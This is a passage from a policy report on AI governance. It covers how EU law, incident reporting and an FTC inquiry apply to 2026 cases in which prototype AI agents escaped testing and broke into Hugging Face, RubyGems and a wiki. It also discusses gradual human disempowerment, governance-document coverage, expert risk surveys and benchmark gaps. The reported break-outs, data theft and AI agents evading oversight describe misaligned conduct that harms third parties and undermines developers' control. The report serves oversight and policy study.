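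The Commission has at least three ways to make that case against OpenAI. It could rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part and which OpenAI contrasted with the "pre-release" model. It could treat the prototype and a released model as the same model if they came from the same pre-training run, though OpenAI has said only that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Or it could argue that OpenAI's internal use of the prototype amounted to putting it into service, which would probably require some of that use to have been in the EU.

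The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, often with safeguards turned down. If every failed test created legal risk, a company might run fewer tests, or gentler ones that revealed less. A university group should also be able to experiment without needing a compliance department.

Those reasons apply less well to these models. Almost every university already falls below the computing threshold for systemic risk. The exemption is also based on the assumption that research stays in the laboratory, where its risks fall mainly on the people who chose to run it. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. It would be odd for a developer to have fewer duties for a more dangerous model simply because the model was too experimental to sell.

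Still, a court has to apply the definitions as legislators wrote them, and the exemption argument is probably stronger under that wording for a prototype that nobody in Europe ever used. Some American states, including California, avoided this problem by making their laws apply at an earlier stage. Huxiu notes that Illinois's new law expressly lists development among the activities that trigger it, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still apply at deployment.

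### Why later incidents may go unreported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but future ones may not be.

This case could be an exception for two reasons. First, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had apparently been released, accounted for 5% of the activity. That makes it easier to argue that the Act applied, which would otherwise be in doubt. Second, an identifiable victim had compromised servers and missing data, which makes it easier to show one of the four harms in the definition. Even if the Act applied, there might have been nothing to report without that damage. An agent that escaped, looked around and left might meet neither condition, even though its escape would reveal just as much about the developer's containment.

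A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident either. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

The known facts don't establish Soares's claim that the Act required the missing RubyGems report. A pause in registrations is reversible, and nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the agents obtained any keys. If they did, and used them, the case for a report would be much stronger. OpenAI, which would have to file the report, is in the best position to find out.

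Another difficulty is that the Code's deadlines run from when a company learns of its model's involvement, so a company with poor records gets more time than one with good records. The researchers said that OpenAI had still not told RubyGems of its role when they published, four months after the attack. Willison suggests that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

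Fortune (2026) recounts a Reuters report in which unnamed OpenAI employees said they had known about the wiki incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the incident. It called the episode an instance of misalignment, a category that none of the reporting laws include. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts, and that governments want this to change.

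OpenAI has since set up an internal framework to report misalignment faster. The framework may lead to more disclosures than the law does, but OpenAI can change it.

### Information requests and possible investigations

In August, the AI Office sent more than 30 providers requests for information, including whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the incidents themselves. Constantin reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

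Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of both companies, but the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be a separate step, which Bloomberg's sources expect in December or possibly January, according to Stanciuc. The sources also indicated that the Commission might deal with the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, an argument it could use whether or not the break-ins were reportable.

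The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened in July, because it could not impose fines until 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining them over any risk assessment that was still inadequate after that date.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin is more doubtful about the strongest of those powers, the power to restrict or withdraw a model, because a provider can respond that it has shut the model down and moved to another. OpenAI had deactivated the prototype by the end of July, so an order to withdraw it would have achieved nothing. An order to fix how the company tests its models would be more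 useful, but it would also be the order most open to challenge under the research exemption.

### The American inquiry

The United States has no federal law on AI incidents, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using consumer-protection law. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

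The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, a company acts deceptively if it tells customers that it tests models in secure isolation when it knows it does not. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Neither standard depends on whether a model has been released, so the European dispute over "placing on the market" hardly matters here.

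The FTC's power is also limited because it does not require a company to report a break-out and sets no standard for containing an agent. A developer that publishes detailed safety promises gives the FTC more statements to check than one that says little, which could discourage the transparency that California's law is meant to produce. The FTC would also have to connect a break-in at another company to an injury to consumers. That is plausible if agents took personal data, but much less so if they only copied benchmark answers.

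### What each argument would mean for the next incident

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer in California is testing a model it plans to release in Europe. An agent escapes the test and enters the network of a small software firm, but copies nothing. Staff stop it within an hour.

If the Commission is right that a model's life cycle includes testing, the developer should already have assessed this risk. The AI Office could ask for the assessment, compare it with what happened and demand better containment before release. The developer would probably still not have to file an incident report, because the agent caused none of the four listed harms. The Commission would therefore have more control over how developers prepare, but it might not learn when those preparations fail.

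If the exemption argument is right, the developer has no duty under the AI Act in January. The break-out becomes relevant only when the model is released, and should then be part of the risk assessment. A developer that abandons the model and trains a new one might never have to mention the break-out, even if it kept the same staff, testing methods and network. The AI Office would depend on voluntary disclosure for the models it knows least about.

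California's law would apply to the developer's framework in either case, but the incident would probably be reportable only under the deception clause. The FTC could investigate if the developer had misled its customers about how it runs tests.

Under both readings of the AI Act, any report would go to the AI Office. The software firm might have to work out for itself who had been in its network, as Hugging Face first tried to do.

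## Gradual loss of human influence, a risk without an incident

Investigators could put a date on most of the 2026 break-ins. People could also lose control of their institutions without any such event, by handing over one decision after another to AI for good reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in detail, without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities or AI systems that seek power.

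### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need their work and cooperation.
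3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that hurts people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a problem in one spreads.
6. If all three drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

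In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, they will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need their taxes. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the country with AI would need its citizens even less.

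Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep it going.

Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, the payments replace lost wages, but citizens then rely on the government for income while it no longer needs their taxes.

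In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have little influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it.

### Who would lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, objects that people would still own capital. Even if nobody earned wages, human shareholders would receive the profits of AI-run companies, and governments could tax any money AI systems earned. Most people might lose their influence, but business owners and political leaders would keep theirs. The notes offer a guess that all humans losing power to AI that does what its designers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

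David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a historical counterexample in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This shows that owners can lose power, but the aristocracy lost it to other people, so the example is better evidence that power will shift between people than that everyone will lose it.

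The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from better AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute, gives reasons to doubt this. By the time people wanted to take decisions back from AI, they might lack the skills to make them, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so they might never feel a loss. That is possible but hard to test, since a critic could treat anybody's contentment as a sign of the problem.

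Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would put up with the process for so long. He argues that writers on gradual scenarios describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows the process, such as organised resistance. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation and explain why each might fail. But Jedlička is right that they treat conflict too briefly. People who expect to lose their jobs and their vote may fight over AI long before they lose either, and that conflict could change society's course.

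Finally, handing decisions to AI might be good for people. According to the notes, humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system could decide better. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice loses nothing important. The case is harder if the advice gets worse and the patient can no longer find another doctor.

The objections make the disempowerment of every human look unlikely unless AI is at least somewhat misaligned. They do much less to rule out a future in which most people lose their influence, and no framework covered so far would reliably detect that either.

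### An agency that passes every assessment

A hypothetical disability benefits agency in an EU country automates its work over eight years, using a tool that makes recommendations to staff. The override rate is the share of those recommendations that staff change.

| Year | What changes | Why it passes | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A tool sorts claims by type and checks for missing documents | It does a narrow procedural task | Decide every claim |
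| 2030 | A new tool recommends decisions | It makes fewer errors than caseworkers and shows less bias | Approve each decision, overriding 12% |
| 2032 | The tool approves clear claims by itself | Applicants get their money sooner, and a person still signs each refusal | Sign refusals, overriding 4% |
| 2034 | Another tool reviews appeals | It records its reasons, and a person signs the result | Sign appeals, overriding 1% |
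| 2036 | A general-purpose model drafts options for new eligibility rules | Drafting policy is not a listed high-risk use | The minister picks an option |

Every step could be lawful, well documented and an improvement on the last. But assessors compare each new tool only with the arrangement it replaces, and nobody compares the agency in 2036 with the agency in 2028. By 2036 it has cut its caseworkers from 400 to 60, and few of those who remain could decide a difficult claim from scratch. The 1% override rate could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that staff have stopped reading the files.

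The EU's high-risk rules would catch some of this. Article 14 covers automation bias, and an inspector could check whether the people signing refusals have enough time and knowledge to disagree. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) warns that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person is only a "symbolic approver". But an inspector examining one tool would have no reason to ask whether the agency could still work without it or whether 30 other agencies had made the same changes.

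In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) identify this as a general weakness of the EU AI Act and NIST's framework. Both focus on harm to individuals and on specific uses, and offer few ways to assess the combined effect on institutions.

Tests for catastrophic risk would miss the agency's case for a different reason. A model can judge benefit claims well without being able to design a pathogen or break into a network, so it need not cross any capability threshold. Chin lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk, but notes that no single agent or event defines it. A developer cannot find the problem by testing the model in a laboratory, and Chin concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen as society adopts AI.

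The agency would also have little to report. Incident rules already work poorly for continuing harm, and in this case the applicants may even be better off. If the tool wrongly refused a claim, that might count as a serious incident, but the agency would report the error, fix it and continue automating.

### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a way to connect compliance work with catastrophe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The paper distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes that outcome, from *accumulative* risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse.

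Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may keep running smoothly after people have lost control of them. Kasirzadeh's scenario instead ends in disaster. By 2040, AI has spread disinformation, enabled mass surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries that might have cooperated go to war.

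The harms she thinks could combine into a catastrophe are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. NIST's list of generative AI risks covers several of them, including disinformation, information security and privacy. If she is right, a company that reduces these ordinary harms also makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, so compliance categories are partly suited to addressing catastrophic risk.

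They are only partly right, because each organisation assesses only its own systems. Suppose three payment companies each have a 1% chance per year of an outage caused by a faulty AI model. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three have an outage in the same year is one in a million. If all three use the same model and would fail together, the chance is 1%, but their risk registers would look the same as if the faults were independent.

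Kasirzadeh calls this kind of gap the "risk fragmentation problem". She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors, share data, and watch for accumulated disruption nearing a critical threshold, much as financial regulators track risk across banks. She would also keep central oversight of the most advanced models, because monitoring slow trends would do little against an abrupt takeover.

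The evidence that such harms accumulate is thin. Failures cascade through power grids and automated financial markets, but Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she says researchers still need to test it with simulations. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her point about speed, but it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse because the world recovered.

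Other work supports parts of the argument:

- In a theoretical model by researchers at MIT, accurate AI advice helps each user but discourages people from learning for themselves, which erodes the knowledge everybody shares. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off.
- *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with AI, but distinguishes it from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Teams of people and AI could connect the two, if they outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.
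- *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) simulates institutions that lose 8% of their capacity a year through delegation and another 9% through disuse. These rates are shaky. Two of the studies cited in support report *monthly* losses of at least 10%, which would come to more than 70% over a year.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that current uses of AI show early signs of seven ways it could weaken democratic institutions. In one, officials receive so many well-written AI-generated submissions that they can no longer tell what the public wants, even though no single submission breaks a rule. These early signs make the individual mechanisms credible but do not establish that they combine into a catastrophe.

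### How to measure a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the complexity of legislation. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already collects such indicators. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains that the main difficulty is that adoption is not the same as disempowerment. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may have less control or be able to build far more than before.

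Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to measure who can decide. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, and it is *minimal* if it needs every one of them. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

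For example, on an appeals panel of three members who decide by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three such coalitions.

| Panel | All-human pairs | Mixed pairs | All-AI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people, one AI system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One person, two AI systems | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The minimal coalition stays the same size in every row, but by the last row the AI systems can outvote the only person. Tracking such figures over several years would reveal a trend that separate assessments miss.

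Counting votes works less well as a measure of human influence when people formally keep their votes but AI shapes the choices. The agency's minister has the only vote on eligibility rules, but a model has drafted every option. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control* and treat it as one of three ways that AI can reduce human influence, along with removing people from decisions and giving AI systems decision-making power of their own.

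*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing the people who sign refusals by sending them cases they ought to flag. If the agency planted 100 plainly wrong refusals, catching 95 would show that staff were checking the decisions they signed, while catching only 10 would show that their signatures were a formality. A commenter on the post adds that even alert reviewers may fail when their institution responds slowly or fears liability.

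### Too vague for a law?

Legislators would struggle to write a duty to prevent gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but does not specify how that influence is divided among people. A court could hardly fine a company for reducing human influence in a country from 0.7 to 0.6, especially when thousands of other organisations had contributed.

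The lack of an agreed definition of disempowerment is a strong objection to a general prohibition but a weaker one to narrower rules. Climate law can limit emissions without first defining a ruined climate. Similarly, a government would not need to define disempowerment to require public bodies to publish their override rates, the results of tests with planted errors, and the number of staff who could still do the work without AI.

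Several proposals from 2026 are specific enough to start from. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure, and that organisations check whether they could still return decisions to people. They suggest that NIST could add the make-up of decisive coalitions to the risks it measures. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want records of decisions made with AI and less dependence on a single supplier. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* calls for US federal law to keep decisions made with AI accountable.

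Publishing figures would cost little, but requiring minimum levels of human participation could be expensive. If the benefits agency had to keep 200 caseworkers it no longer seemed to need, it would face pressure to drop the rule in every budget round. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries to evade limits that cost them a lot, and to fall behind competitors if they comply alone. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

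## What governance documents and public tests cover

Few governments have written rules against a gradual loss of human influence. Researchers have counted how often AI laws, bills and guidelines mention that risk and 23 others, and have sorted the questions in well-known AI tests in a similar way. The counts help answer the first two of the four questions, whether anyone names a risk and whether anyone has a duty to address it. But they depend heavily on which documents and tests the researchers chose.

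### A map of a thousand documents

The largest count is a joint project of researchers at MIT and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It applies the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository to the documents in CSET's AGORA database. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot covering more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 update, published under the same title, covers more than 1,000.

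Checking 1,000 documents for 24 risks takes 24,000 judgements, so the team had a language model make them. The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. For example, a bill that never mentions AI systems resisting shutdown gets a 1 for that risk. It gets a 2 if it warns about the risk in a sentence or two, and a 3 only if it sets out clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its *AI Governance Map* after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are very few for checking rare subjects. About one US federal document in 18 mentions AI pursuing its own goals, so six picked at random would have a 71% chance of including none. Unless the team deliberately chose documents on that subject, the comparison could hardly show whether the model recognises it. The *AI Governance Map* reports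 that a systematic validation study is still under way.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when it contains only general language about governance. For an earlier version of the map, it warned readers not to rely on the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model had badly misinterpreted the term. Such errors inflate the counts, so they would not explain why a risk scores low.

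The documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency. The five subjects they cover least are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

Most of the documents are American, and many never became law. The model classified documents as "hard law" if they contain legally enforceable obligations. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 43% of these are in force, 46% are defunct, and the rest are still proposals. A document that scores 3 for a risk may therefore be a bill that failed years ago. The map shows what American legislators and officials have written about more reliably than it shows what companies have to do.

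The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* reports that governance documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment, operation and monitoring. The 2026 break-ins happened earlier in the lifecycle, during training and testing.

### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the map's scores for 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They measured *breadth*, the share of documents that mention a risk, and *depth*, the share of those mentions that receive a score of 3.

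| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
| Privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 43% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25% |
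| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11% |

Federal officials address some catastrophic risks and neglect others. More documents deal in detail with weapons and cyberattacks than with unfair discrimination, and only two of the 24 risks are treated in detail by more. The neglect is worst for concentration of power and multi-agent risks, which few documents mention and almost none treat in detail.

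Only 38 documents raise the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, but they go into detail slightly more often than documents that raise system security. Depth figures are also unstable when so few documents raise a risk. For example, a second detailed document on multi-agent risks would roughly double the figure in the last row.

The figures in the weapons row are uncertain because an appendix in Hung and colleagues' paper swaps the definitions of the fraud category and the weapons and cyberattacks category. The paper also numbers the two differently from the Repository. If the names are wrong and the definitions are right, 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks and 62 treat them in detail, a depth of 39%. The names may be wrong, because only 20% of the documents counted under fraud mention the finance sector, a surprisingly low share. Under either reading, weapons and cyberattacks get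 more detailed treatment than most risks.

#### Why 5.6% is easy to misread

Many of the other 94.4% of documents had no reason to discuss loss of control. One is a section of a flood-forecasting law. The section covers research fellowships at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible topic.

Comparing one risk with another is safer. Of the research documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, 63% mentioned unfair discrimination and 49% mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. Federal documents mention both less often, as expected, since most are not lists of risks. But they mention discrimination about a fifth as often as the research documents do, and AI pursuing its own goals only about a ninth as often. Mentions of dangerous capabilities fall much less, from 26% to 18%. Federal officials seem to have accepted more readily that AI could be dangerous in someone's hands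 than that it might act against the people running it.

The study also gives every document equal weight, so a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. It leaves out state laws, such as California's SB 53, and general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Its coverage ends before the 2026 break-ins and the federal practices on "control incidents" that followed in October. Those practices would add only one document to the count.

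A different choice of documents can reverse the ranking. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores prominent AI policies, including those of the frontier developers. Of its eight categories, alignment and control has the highest average score, 1.04, and economic risks the lowest, 0.30. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scores 2.3 on alignment and control, and the EU AI Act 1.3. The scores are the post's own judgements, but the result makes sense. A few policies about frontier models discuss loss of control at length, but they have little effect on a count of several hundred documents on subjects from procurement to flood research. Even among the policies the post selected, none clearly covers monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

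Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit a category regulators already know, such as privacy, than when they are complex or cumulative harms with no obvious responsible party. Some brief coverage may also be deliberate, to leave regulators room to adapt, and some may be symbolic, but a document's wording doesn't show which.

### What experts expect

Few documents may mention a risk because it is minor. Saeri's survey, which supplied one of the earlier thresholds for "catastrophic", provides expert opinion to check this against. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

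For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on the catastrophic level meant giving a 20% chance, over the next five years, of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments add no further AI safeguards, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

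| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards | Federal documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 112 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 21 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 38 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 251 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Under 10% | 91 |

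Saeri reports that safeguards reduced the risk by eight percentage points, and adding these back gives the figure of about 17%. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the five most severe risks by average score, although false information was. Averaging raises the rank of risks that are likely to do moderate harm, and false information is presumably one of those. AI pursuing its own goals was also not among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%.

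The largest mismatch between expert concern and document coverage is over concentration of power. Experts rank it among the most severe risks on every measure, but only one federal document covers it in detail. The mismatch is smaller but still considerable for AI pursuing its own goals. Experts give this risk about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as competitive dynamics, which appears in more than six times as many documents.

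#### Belief and frequency

Saeri describes percentages like these as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The 21.5% is an average of opinions, not a measured rate. An insurer can count past accidents to estimate that 2% of drivers will have one this year, but nobody has watched many societies develop AI for five years and counted how many had a catastrophe. The survey's 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

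There are reasons to suspect that the figures are too high:

- Experts rated risks in their own fields, which they may have chosen because they were worried. Some nominated themselves for the survey.
- Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.
- The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.
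- All 24 risks, a list that includes exposure to toxic content, kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards. Some experts may have put five points in the last box as a way of saying "unlikely".

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But at least one of them defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so the gap is weak evidence of who is right.

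The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it also has weaknesses. The number of experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 to 163, and they disagreed particularly widely about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no historical record. The survey also came before the 2026 break-ins, which may have changed some experts' views.

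Experts agreed more about who should act. Across nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Governments have mostly not placed binding duties on those developers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of places that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or regional rule-makers. They count the EU as one of the twenty. They coded individual provisions from the primary texts rather than scoring whole documents, and recorded where a jurisdiction had no rule.

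They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Coverage is broad. Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have them in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in strategies, guidance, voluntary codes and bills.

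Even the binding rules mostly apply to someone other than the model's developer. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and four-fifths of the bodies involved had mandates that predate it. A financial regulator, for example, might require a bank to report an outage that an AI model caused but require nothing of the company that trained the model.

Prohibitions also concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI to defraud people takes effect when someone commits fraud, whereas a ban on releasing a model that can copy itself to other computers would take effect before anyone was harmed, provided someone had tested for that ability. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act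 on its findings.

The incident rules have the same gaps that Gomez and colleagues found in Europe and California. For example, they do not require anyone to report near misses.

A government with no frontier developer has some excuse, because it cannot inspect a laboratory abroad and a company might respond to a demanding law by withdrawing its product. The EU makes the duty a condition of selling in its market, which is harder for a small country to copy. Some governments are trying anyway, and Schwab and colleagues count draft rules in Kenya and Nigeria among the most demanding in their sample for model providers. Their paper is a working draft with figures as of 30 July, and the Kenyan and Nigerian rules could become law or lapse.

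### What six public benchmarks ask

A duty to evaluate models also depends on tests that measure the right things. *Benchmarks* are standard sets of questions or tasks that let outsiders compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether six benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the EU's Code of Practice lists as sources of systemic risk.

They reviewed the technical documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. They selected five of the benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Another, BBQ, tests for social bias.

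A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the questions into 22 categories, 13 for capabilities and nine for propensities. The final Code has 14 capabilities and ten propensities. On 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are good, though a sample of that size would mostly test common categories such as bias.

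| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting changes to goals | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
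| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or failed coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

A question can belong to several categories, so the numbers add up to more than the total. Some of them also vary within the paper, where a second table gives 106,680 questions for hallucination and 55,831 for bias. Hallucination accounts for 53.7% of all questions, or 61.6% if each benchmark counts equally. The main result, the five zeros, is the same in both tables.

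Large numbers in the table do not guarantee good coverage. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a possible hallucination. But a model may get a historical date wrong only because it lacks that information.

Prandi and colleagues assign 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control, but even that figure overstates how much attention the subject gets. Of these questions, 813 fall under misalignment, and most of those test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer all of them correctly and still disable its monitor. The other 31 questions cover autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking.

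Their figure for harmful manipulation, 88.2% coverage, is instead too high, because they count every question on hallucination or bias as relevant to manipulation and add up categories that can overlap. Only 642 questions test persuasion or deception directly.

### The tests that the corpus left out

The zeros accurately describe the six benchmarks, but they are much weaker evidence of how developers test their models. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use specialised, often confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They argue that these tests do not fill the gap because they are not part of a standard, public system of accountability.

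That is a fair complaint about accountability, but the choice of benchmarks also made the gap look larger. The corpus left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark, even though the paper's own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported results on it. It included Humanity's Last Exam, for which none of the five companies had reported results. It excluded coding tests as having little direct relevance to safety, although an agent that can rewrite software has one of the skills it would need to get around a control.

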